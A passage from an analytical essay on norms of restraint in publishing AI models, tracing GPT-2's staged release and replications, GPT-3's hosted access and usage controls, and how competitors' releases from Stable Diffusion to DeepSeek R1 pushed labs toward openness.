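Large companies had means of restraint that universities lacked. Their researchers had to pass an internal review before publishing, and the companies employed lawyers, press officers and policy staff whose job was to consider the consequences. A European doctoral student told Shevlane that a company could tell a researcher on $200,000 a year to follow its norms, whereas academics work in many institutions and countries with nobody in charge. Policy staff also talked to their counterparts elsewhere. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, held a dinner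 where researchers and managers discussed whether to check papers for possible misuse before publication. They did not agree, but one senior manager left wanting to look into adding such a check to their lab's review.

### A student changes his mind

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had no employer to restrain him. On June 6 he announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he wrote that he would publish the model on July 1 "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to."

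Leahy told Shevlane that he had taken OpenAI for a big organization hoarding information out of greed. He also thought its warnings had turned GPT-2 into a myth. This may have put off established researchers, but it made a replication "much cooler" to Leahy, who thought of himself as a hacker. In terms of the repeated game, OpenAI's restraint had raised the reward for defecting, and Leahy was an entrant with almost nothing to lose by releasing and a good deal of fame to gain.

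Leahy had emailed OpenAI when he published his post, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and two of GPT-2's creators. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had publicly, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea as an example. After the call, Leahy was better informed and had a friendlier view of OpenAI, but he was still inclined to publish.

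Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. The researcher thought publishing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but that far more dangerous systems would come later and labs would need to feel free to take their time over them. In the researcher's view, OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-2 back was an early attempt to establish that habit, and Leahy would be helping to break it.

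This convinced Leahy at once. He did not want to become the famous first person to refuse to cooperate. The existing norm, as he described it to Shevlane, was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and he decided that he had been part of the problem. On June 13 he announced that he would not release the model.

The argument that persuaded Leahy did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, so it could work on people who thought OpenAI was exaggerating. But it relied on the listener caring about long-term AI safety, as Leahy did. He already admired the institute's work, and the same appeal might have meant little to someone else.

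The public lost little by not getting the model itself. Leahy conceded in an *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than GPT-2. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more training data, which he could have gathered with another month and more money.

### The groups that released

On August 20, OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter model and reported that "coordination is difficult, but possible." It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. Coordination was difficult partly because labs had to talk candidly about unreleased, proprietary systems and often didn't know whom to contact at another organization.

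Two days later, a full-size replication was online. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had built it, largely by adapting Grover's published code. On standard tests, the replication scored slightly below the full GPT-2 and above the 774-million-parameter version.

The students argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being hard, and they had shown that it was not. They reasoned that attackers could also replicate the model, so withholding it mainly hindered defenders, who needed it to detect machine-written text. They also wanted to let other researchers build on the model. They had asked GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no reply, and they did not tell OpenAI's policy team that they planned to publish.

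In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters whose output was easier to steer. A user could, for example, request text in the style of an online forum for conspiracy theories. Some critics of OpenAI had considered GPT-2 too hard to control to be much use to a propagandist, a weakness that CTRL addressed. Its creators asked users not to promote violence or hatred with it, but admitted that the request had no legal force.

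Salesforce's researchers defended the release, arguing that other scientists needed the model to check the results and that well-meaning people needed it to prepare defences. They also argued that scientists can't be expected to observe voluntary moratoriums on their own work. In a companion paper, they noted that training a model like GPT-2 cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, while adapting a published model to a new task could cost as little as $3. They concluded that because users could reshape a model so cheaply, its effects depended on what happened after release, and its creators should not be the main target of governance.

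OpenAI's policy staff drew the opposite conclusion from the same costs. They reasoned that when few can afford to train a model but almost anyone can adapt it, its creator has the best chance to influence its use, and loses that chance by publishing the weights. I find no answer to this in the Salesforce argument, which shows that users matter but doesn't rule out that developers do too.

Salesforce had also consulted the Partnership on AI, and cited this as a way of bringing in values from across society. Shevlane found the consultation "theatrical rather than substantive". The Partnership's staff supplied a list of questions about possible consequences and did not recommend release. Its member organizations took no part. Salesforce answered privately, and when Shevlane asked to see the answers, the company said they were confidential. Still, Salesforce probably would not have gone to this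 trouble if it had felt no pressure to hold back.

The largest Grover model followed the same month. Its creators reasoned that one more large model would do little harm because several others were already public.

### Who paid for the replications

In the week of the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* what a replication would cost. GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so the estimate assumed eighty processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, and trial and error could double that. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000. The later replications came close to the $50,000 estimate.

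| Project | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| Leahy's replication | About $43,000, almost all donated by Google |
| Brown replication, one training run | About $50,000, donated by Google |
| Brown replication, all ten models trained | About $500,000, donated by Google |

The Brown students' best model was their first, so most of the half million dollars was wasted. They had put that figure in their post, whose title included "because you can too", but removed the figure after a reader asked who had a spare $500,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a careful group could replicate GPT-2 for under $10,000 if it was willing to train for more than a month.

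Leahy spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. He used Google's AI chips, called TPUs, which the company lends to researchers through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme. He more or less gave up when the chips he had were too weak for the full model. Then Google's team emailed to ask for feedback and find out what he was working on. When he told them, they surprised him by offering a much larger cluster.

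Google had a commercial reason to be generous with its TPU chips. Code for training a large model has to suit a particular kind of chip, and adapting it to another takes work. If the first public replications ran on TPUs, anyone building on them would find it easiest to use TPUs too, and companies would have to pay for them. Gokaslan called GPT-2 "really good marketing" for the chips, since for a time they were by far the easiest way to train such a model. Nvidia, which sells competing graphics processors, had a similar reason to publish Megatron's code. Once it did, according to Gokaslan, a high-school student with enough money could train a model like GPT-2 on Nvidia's hardware.

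Both companies still wanted to avoid blame. Google's team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention. The students' post added that Google's help was not an endorsement of their views. Gokaslan offered the commercial explanation, which fits the facts, although Leahy's theory was that somebody at Google found the whole thing funny.

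A chip seller thus gains from replication whether or not it publishes a model. Nvidia could keep its weights private, in line with the norm, and still sell the chips used to train similar models. Google's TPU staff helped the Grover and CTRL teams too, so Google supported every major release that undercut OpenAI's schedule.

The cost barrier also fell quickly, by a factor of roughly 600 in seven years. In a note that Simon Willison reposted in January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that OpenAI originally spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2, and that beating its score now cost about $73, for three hours on a single machine. Restraint that relies on expensive training lasts only until the cost falls, though a lab can prolong it by building a much more expensive model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020.

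### What the delay achieved

Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. An attacker had to wait about four to seven months to download a model comparable to the full GPT-2. The range probably depends on which release one counts, since emailed copies of Grover became available after three and a half months and CTRL after seven.

That was longer than some experts had predicted. Howard expected a replication after "at least a couple of months", and a professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could manage it in a month or two. Part of the difference came from people choosing to wait. The Grover team had a comparable model in May but did not publish it until September.

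Most followers, however, tied their restraint to OpenAI's schedule and expected it to end within months. They could comply without accepting OpenAI's view of the risk and without giving up much business. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether they would have held back for years, or with large revenues at stake.

The delay may not have prevented much harm either. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then the Brown replication had been public for more than two months. The simplest explanation is that GPT-2 was less dangerous than its creators feared, and they had said from the start that they were unsure. It is also possible that nobody had yet learned to exploit such models, or that the misuse went unseen.

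There is somewhat better evidence that they achieved their second aim, which was to change what labs considered normal. Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters in early 2020 but didn't release the weights, and Google did the same with a large chatbot. OpenAI's senior employee believed that the warnings had changed how the press covered AI, so that a company could no longer present a new model as pure good news. But neither company's researchers agreed to be interviewed, and both companies had commercial reasons for secrecy. By the test set out earlier, the clearest evidence of a norm is that Leahy, Zellers and AI21 held back models they would otherwise have released. There is less evidence that defectors were penalized. Shevlane's account mentions no penalties for the Brown students or Salesforce, whereas OpenAI took plenty of abuse for holding back.

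Much of that abuse concerned publicity. OpenAI had briefed journalists before the announcement, and researchers complained that reporters got to try the model before scientists did. Many concluded that the warnings were meant to advertise an ordinary result. Researchers already resented how easily big companies attracted credit, and OpenAI was looking for investors that year. Any lab that practises restraint openly will face this suspicion, because calling a model dangerously capable also implies that the lab has achieved something.

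The complaint about access had more practical consequences, because OpenAI's caution towards researchers helped to produce a public replication of GPT-2. Only four outside groups became partners. When the Grover team asked for access, OpenAI offered a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights or control over how the model's words were sampled. The team needed both for its research, so it built its own model, and the Grover code then made the replication easier. The Brown students who replicated GPT-2 had also begun by wanting to study it.

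Shevlane argues that wider access for researchers would have strengthened the staged release. I agree, though Zellers's email list shows how easily such access could have leaked. In 2019 OpenAI saw no good way to let thousands of academics study a model without handing them a copy.

Howard also argued that a price of $100,000 would stop small organizations but not a government trying to sway a foreign election, which he considered the most likely serious misuse. Withholding the weights would therefore leave many defenders without tools that the worst attackers could still get. But he valued the warning time, and compared publishing a dangerous model without notice to publishing a software flaw before anyone can fix it. When asked whether OpenAI should release the model, he said he didn't know.

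### Which model is new enough to withhold?

Staged release makes sense only if a lab can identify something its model does that is both dangerous and not yet widely available. Shevlane calls this the identification problem. It is hard in AI because progress usually comes in small steps, which academic careers encourage. Credit for a paper goes mainly to its first and last authors, so if fifty researchers spent three years on one large project, most of them would get little. They do better by publishing many small improvements, so no single paper stands out as the one that introduced a dangerous capability.

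One researcher mocked OpenAI's decision by pointing out that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by only 0.8 points, and was apparently "dangerous now". The test measures perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, and GPT-2 lowered the record from 18.3 to 17.5. On another test, LAMBADA, it lowered the record from 99 to 8.6. GPT-2 could look like a small improvement or a very large one depending on the test, and neither test measured how well it could deceive people.

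Most groups judged a model's danger by its parameter count and released models up to the size that OpenAI had already published. Parameter count was easy to check but a poor guide to danger. Grover generated better fake news than GPT-2 because of its training data, and CTRL's main advance was that users could steer it.

The need to show something new also narrowed the discussion of risks. OpenAI concentrated on text generation, where GPT-2 was clearly ahead. Language models can also sort and search huge quantities of text, which is useful for surveillance, but Google's BERT model was already public and did this about as well. Withholding GPT-2 would have made no visible difference to the surveillance risk, so that risk received little attention, although it may have been at least as large as the risk from generated text.

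Small steps also give each developer a reasonable excuse to release its model. OpenAI released its 355-million-parameter model partly because others could already build one like it. The Brown students argued that others could easily replicate the full model, and the Grover team pointed out that large models were already online. Each release made the next one easier to justify. By the time OpenAI published the full GPT-2, anyone could already download three other models of about the same size.

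## What kept large language models restricted from 2020 to 2022

Others released replications of GPT-2 within seven months, before OpenAI had finished its own staged release. OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, stayed restricted much longer. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020, and for about two years nobody outside the company could download a comparable model.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies by the research organization Rethink Priorities, identified nine similar models that other developers built before May 2022. None of those developers made the weights widely available. High costs, revenue from hosted access, company hierarchies and researchers' opinions all helped to keep the models restricted, but some of these factors did not depend on a norm.

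### The cost of copying GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Training it took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, compared with an estimated 2.5 × 10²¹ for GPT-2. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), measures training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so GPT-3 took about 3,600 and GPT-2 about 30.

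Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million, and that experiments and failed attempts brought the total to $49 million. Both figures are rough, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. Replicating GPT-2 had cost about $50,000, which Google donated.

Connor Leahy, the student who decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, became a leading member of EleutherAI, a loose research collective that set out to replicate GPT-3. This time he wanted to publish, because he thought safety researchers needed to study such models before riskier ones arrived. GPT-2 fitted on a single graphics processor, but engineers had to split GPT-3 across many machines. Leahy told Shevlane that he could not have done this alone, but that five to ten good engineers could.

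Hardware was the bigger obstacle. Google lent EleutherAI some TPU chips but could not spare enough for long enough, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered to buy graphics processors for the project if EleutherAI helped test them. CoreWeave ordered hundreds, but a global chip shortage delayed delivery.

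The table shows how open models caught up. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) lists the licences of the GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM models.

| Developer and model | Released | Parameters | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, first large model | Summer 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone |
| EleutherAI, GPT-NeoX | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone, for any purpose |
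| Meta, OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | Researchers on request, for non-commercial use |
| BigScience, BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone, under a licence that forbids some uses |

Meta was the first to deliberately match GPT-3 and share the result. Its final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million, a seventh of what OpenAI had paid two years earlier. Newer Nvidia chips were up to six times as efficient, and other developers had published methods and software for training large models. A senior OpenAI employee had called the company's cost advantage "tiny" and expected it to last a year at most.

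Cost did not stop the richest companies from training large models. By December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher. Figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) show that training Gopher took about 1.7 times as much computing as GPT-3, and that Google's later PaLM took roughly eight times as much as GPT-3. High costs weaken the unilateralist's curse by reducing the number of parties able to release a model, but they give a company that can afford to train one no reason to withhold it.

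They also protected only the weights, not the method, which OpenAI published. Rethink Priorities argues that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build such a model, and mainly lacked knowledge of how useful it would be. It estimates that another developer would have needed about six more months to find this out without OpenAI's papers. Leahy thought the paper had done nearly all the damage on the day it appeared.

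### Selling access instead of copies

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling hosted access to GPT-3, its first commercial product. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research, smaller businesses could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access.

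Developers who wanted to use GPT-3 joined a waiting list. Those who got access had to submit their applications to OpenAI for review before launch. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how risky it was and what the developer would do about misuse. They also asked how open-ended it was, because an application that passed every request straight to GPT-3 would let people bypass OpenAI's other controls. OpenAI barred political applications, adult content and automatic posting on social media.

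After a developer launched an application built on GPT-3, OpenAI staff sometimes got test accounts from the developer and tried to misuse the application. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to check, so OpenAI built software to flag suspicious text. OpenAI could close the accounts of customers who used the model for harassment, spam or deception.

OpenAI could also demand changes to products that used its models. In April 2021, OpenAI found through its monitoring that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. It asked the game's creators to add a filter. Some players complained that the filter also caught innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

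OpenAI had no such power over GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. Hosted access also let academics test GPT-3 without a copy of the model, which eased a conflict that had helped undo the staged release of GPT-2.

Hosted access both earned OpenAI money and gave it control because customers had no copy of the model. They paid by the amount of text they sent and received. Rethink Priorities estimates that generating 150 million words cost $4,000 through OpenAI's service, whereas generating as many by running BLOOM independently for a day cost $240 in computing, plus the labour of a skilled programmer. Publishing GPT-3's weights would have allowed rivals to undercut OpenAI's price. In the repeated game, hosted access raised R, the payoff from holding back.

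Most customers had little reason to insist on having the weights. Leahy estimated that the hardware needed to run GPT-3 cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. With earlier models, developers usually needed their own copy to retrain for a particular task, but they could often get GPT-3 to do a new task by describing it and giving a few examples.

Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel copied the business model. They trained similar models, sold hosted access and adopted very similar rules. Shevlane found that AI21's terms of use often hyperlinked the company's own name to OpenAI's charter.

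The controls had gaps. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, borrowed a doctoral student's access and posted self-help articles generated by GPT-3 online as if a person had written them. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Porr chose to stop after two weeks, and OpenAI had not intervened. Nothing in the text revealed the deception, since a self-help article is harmless if readers know where it came from.

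Hosted access also drew attention to the model. OpenAI had delayed its paper and, according to the senior employee, deliberately made it "big" and "dull" to avoid attracting attention. Public interest peaked nearly two months after the paper came out, when early customers showed GPT-3 writing working code. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up the development of similar models. By selling access, OpenAI gave competitors a reason to pay the cost that had kept them out.

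Revenue gave OpenAI a reason to keep the weights private, but also to make access easier. By early 2022 it had dropped the waiting list in approved countries. That October it stopped making developers wait for approval, according to a notice that a developer copied into the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* shows that on November 9, three weeks before ChatGPT launched, the company stopped requiring developers to register applications.

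OpenAI's explanation, which a user quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, was that automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble. This is plausible because monitoring, unlike a review before launch, can continue for as long as an application is in use, but it catches misuse only after it has begun. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) still requires approval for intermediaries that provide access to its models and for national security and law enforcement uses.

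### Managers who could block a release

In January 2020, Google researchers described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Google had no hosted language model to protect at the time. The researchers withheld Meena's weights, citing the difficulty of making the model safe and unbiased, and said Google might release them in the coming months. In February, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, and also withheld its weights. In 2019, Facebook had declined to publish Pluribus, a program that played poker better than any human, because people could have used it to cheat online, according to a press report.

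The internal reviews that had restrained company researchers during the GPT-2 episode also let managers delay papers. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine months, in both cases partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. The senior OpenAI employee remembered the wait as nerve-racking because another lab might have published first.

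The evidence about motives is uneven. Google stated its reasons for withholding Meena, but the claim that Microsoft withheld Turing-NLG because of the risks and a similar claim about Nvidia's Megatron both come from the OpenAI employee. The companies made these decisions quietly, which spared them the abuse OpenAI had received over GPT-2 but did little to build a norm, because companies cannot expect others to hold back without knowing that anyone has.

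Internal control could also be superficial. When Microsoft published DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies, it left out a small piece of code that users needed to generate replies. Substitutes were easy to find, and one of the model's creators linked to them from the project's page.

Managers can use the same power to suppress warnings. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked its researcher Timnit Gebru to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected that it wanted to avoid the subject. Gebru left the company in the dispute that followed. Internal review enforces what managers want, and they can change their minds. Meta, then called Facebook, kept its poker program Pluribus private in 2019 but shared its language model OPT in 2022.

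### What researchers thought

Company managers also had to consider the researchers they employed and hoped to recruit. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers emailed in September and October 2019, 524 (17 percent) completed at least part of it.

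Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm. They defined this as a discussion of at least an hour that included the lead and senior authors and could lead to real decisions, such as leaving out part of the research. Of the 373 people who answered, 59 percent agreed (20 percent strongly and 39 percent somewhat), a third disagreed, and 6 percent did not know.

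In the same survey, 84 percent of respondents thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 percent thought the same of the trained model. Respondents still favored sharing trained models on average. Their mean answer on a scale from 0 to 5 was about 3.5, halfway between "researchers are encouraged to share" and "researchers need a very strong reason not to share".

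These answers suggest that OpenAI's critics were a vocal minority, and that most respondents would not have objected to a lab withholding a model for a stated reason. But respondents could accept restraint without condemning release, and the survey did not ask whether they would disapprove of a lab that published a dangerous model.

The survey also didn't measure what respondents believed their colleagues thought, though Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires such beliefs. It took place before GPT-3 existed, and 80 percent of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68 percent of a sample of non-respondents. Few academics could have trained a model like GPT-3, so their opinions mattered mainly if companies cared about their approval.

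### Which supports needed a norm?

The cost of building large language models restricted them even without a norm of restraint. EleutherAI, for example, wanted to publish a full-size copy of GPT-3 but could not afford to.

Revenue was also reason enough for OpenAI to keep GPT-3's weights private, even without a norm. OpenAI listed it first among its reasons for doing so, and its evidence of danger was modest. The GPT-3 paper reported that staff who monitored forums for misuse had found no successful use of language models by low- and medium-skilled attackers since GPT-2's release. It described the threat from these attackers as "not immediate", though more reliable models could change that.

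A norm more plausibly explains how companies treated their customers. One OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company published its rules partly to influence how others thought about governing language models, and that few companies selling hosted access reviewed applications so closely. Cohere and AI21 adopted similar rules and joined OpenAI in publishing deployment principles in June 2022. Yet it took OpenAI only months to relax the reviews that went beyond what its business needed, while it continued to withhold the weights that earned it money.

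Company managers could enforce a norm of restraint as effectively as a commercial policy. A norm more plausibly explains the restrictions on Meena and Turing-NLG than those on GPT-3, because Google and Microsoft withheld them before anyone had shown that hosted access to such models would sell. Both companies could still have been protecting a technical lead.

OPT is the clearest case. Meta had already paid for the training, charged nothing for access, and said in *OPT* (2022) that it wanted more researchers to be able to study such models. It let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but made researchers apply for the largest. Neither cost nor revenue explains that limit, but fear of criticism might, which would point to a norm. The limit did not hold for long. Two months later, anyone could download BLOOM, a model of the same size from BigScience, a research collaboration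 organized by Hugging Face. In 2019, Hugging Face had chosen not to release a larger model before OpenAI did.

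## What happens when one company releases anyway

A month after BLOOM came out, the London start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. OpenAI and Google had models that could do the same. Google kept its model private, and OpenAI was still admitting people from a waiting list, which it dropped five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release.

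The table compares this episode with three others in which one company released, or lost control of, something that others were holding back. Each lag is the time from the release to the incumbents' response.

| Held back | Release | Response | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators | Stable Diffusion, August 22, 2022 | OpenAI opens DALL-E 2 to all, September 28, 2022 | 37 |
| | | Google previews public image demos, November 2, 2022 | 72 |
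| Chatbots | ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | Google announces Bard, February 6, 2023 | 68 |
| | | Anthropic says it has begun deploying Claude, March 8, 2023 | 98 |
| | | Google opens Bard to the public, March 21, 2023 | 111 |
| Open weights | LLaMA leak, March 3, 2023 | Meta publishes Llama 2, July 18, 2023 | 137 |
| | DeepSeek R1, January 20, 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, August 5, 2025 | 197 |
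| Face search | Press exposes Clearview AI, January 18, 2020 | Google and Meta had not followed by February 2026 | More than 2,200, with no response |

A short lag does not prove that the release caused the response, because the incumbent may have been planning the same step already.

### Image generators

OpenAI showed DALL-E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in spring 2022, then let in about 1,000 people a week, according to its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). The service rejected requests for explicit pictures or for famous people by name, and OpenAI banned users who kept trying. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew criticized the company in an online post later that year but knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive pictures out of DALL-E 2.

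Google published a paper about its Imagen model but released no code or public demonstration. Human raters preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's, so Google was not withholding an inferior product. The paper gave possible misuse and bias among its reasons for not releasing the model. Part of the training data came from a web collection known to contain pornography and racist slurs, and early tests suggested that Imagen tended to depict people with lighter skin.

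Stability AI also began with a staged release, offering the Stable Diffusion weights to researchers who applied for access (*Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*). Someone leaked them online a few days before the public release, according to Casper and colleagues, so the application process made little difference. On August 22 the company released the weights to everyone. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two precautions, a licence that made users responsible for legal and ethical use and a filter whose settings they could change. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer has. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing."

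When OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 in September, it said that better filters had made this possible. It had also been widening access for months. OpenAI promised in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), dated 33 days before Stable Diffusion's release, to invite a million people from the waiting list within weeks. DALL-E 2 would probably have opened soon anyway, but Stable Diffusion may have brought the date forward, since OpenAI was charging $15 for 115 credits and now had a free competitor.

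Google, which did not sell images, did much less. It kept Imagen itself private. 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories* (2022) reports that the company previewed two playful demonstrations, one for designing a city and one for inventing a monster.

OpenAI also kept control of DALL-E. When it let developers build on the model that November, it sold hosted access, as it had with GPT-3, and kept the weights private.

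Stability AI could not easily become more careful. It delayed version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion to work on safeguards, but Runway, which had helped develop the model, released that version in October. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, then withdrew the request. For version 2.0, Stability AI removed sexual images. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told Mercury that this was mainly to make it harder to produce sexual images of children. Users complained, and those who disliked the change could retrain the model or stay with an older one, as many did. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that more than two years later, people were still downloading version 1.5 over three million times a month.

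### Chatbots

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in 2021. From August 2022 outsiders could try it in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only through three narrow exercises, one of which was a conversation meant to stick to dogs. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research.

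OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Developers could already use models from the same series, GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's API, but ChatGPT was a free web page where anyone could talk to the model without knowing how to program. Competitors were holding back similar systems, as OpenAI had earlier done with GPT-2 in the hope that others would follow its example.

OpenAI had already been moving away from its 2019 position. It had sold hosted access since 2020 and had just stopped reviewing applications before launch, so ChatGPT widened access further. OpenAI also had a stronger model, GPT-4, which had finished training in August, but held it back for testing until the following March.

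In December, Google employees asked their managers whether the company had missed its chance. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Gizmodo's account of the meeting contrasts Google with start-ups that had little to lose. That contrast describes an entrant's incentive to release from the incumbent's point of view.

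About two months later, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. The week before, Pichai had promised investors that Google's latest AI would reach the public "very soon" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). Inside the company, managers had declared a "code red" and reorganized teams. Under competitive pressure, they also created a fast track, called the "green lane", through the internal review that had helped keep Google's earlier models private.

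Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, said Google waited because of worries about publicity, according to Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. People at Google remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. Pichai has put more weight on quality. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports him saying that LaMDA still gave answers that could be dangerous or inconsistent. In remarks quoted by PPC Land, he said the version he saw internally was "a lot more toxic".

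Pichai was defending himself against the charge that he had missed a market, so his account deserves some skepticism. But the fear of embarrassment was reasonable. Two days after Google announced Bard, its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value when people noticed that Bard had made a factual error in an advertisement.

Google also had a commercial reason to wait. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on links, and Google earns much of its income from ads beside those links. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* pointed out that this reason weakened once a competitor existed, because Google could lose the market while it looked for the right business model. Critics would also focus on ChatGPT first, and the public would learn from it to expect mistakes from chatbots. A rival's release can thus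 raise the commercial risk of waiting while making a company's own release less risky.

In April 2023, Google was still holding back a more powerful version of Bard for further testing and offering a limited one instead, AIwire (2023) reported.

Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for changing course. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Its restraint had depended on what others released, since a comparable product would do less to speed up the competition once ChatGPT was public.

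CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signal" for a statement or action whose sender will lose something by backing down. Its report on such signals counts Claude's delayed release among them. The delay was probably costly, but it worked poorly as a signal because Anthropic did not publicly explain it until March 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for three months. Competitors who did not know about the delay could not have matched it.

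### Open weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023. As with the largest OPT model, researchers had to apply for the weights and could not use them commercially. A week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which let users copy them directly from one another.

Meta asked some websites to remove the files, but it did not go back to tighter control. In July it published the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most companies to build products with it. The leak had shown that requiring people to apply for access could not stop a popular model's weights from spreading. It is less clear that the leak changed Meta's plans, because the company had its own reasons to publish and had less to lose by publishing than OpenAI did. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later explained that the company did not make its money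 by selling access to models and that it wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system.

By January 2025, companies including Meta, France's Mistral and China's Alibaba regularly published capable models, but OpenAI offered its best reasoning model, o1, only as a hosted service. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and OpenAI hid most of these steps from users. On January 20 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many tests. Anyone could download, alter and sell R1, read its reasoning, and study a paper on how DeepSeek had trained it.

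R1 also put pressure on prices. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) on its own service, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Because R1's weights were public, other companies could host it too.

Within 17 days OpenAI was showing users more of the reasoning of its newer model o3-mini. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already written on January 31 that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models and needed a different strategy. He added that not all of his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. At the end of March OpenAI promised an open-weight model, then postponed the release twice. When it first explained a delay in detail, it cited safety tests. In August it published two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

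Altman announced his change of position 11 days after R1's release, so most of the 197 days in the table went into building and testing the models. This case is better evidence of a competitor's influence than DALL-E 2, although R1 was only the most prominent of many open models available to customers.

OpenAI did not extend the new policy to its most capable model, GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss and was available only as a hosted service. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI also trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The company concluded that even this version stayed below its own threshold for high risk and added little to what other open models could already do. OpenAI had made the same comparison with other developers' models during the staged release of GPT-2.

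Meta became less certain about openness. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

### Face search

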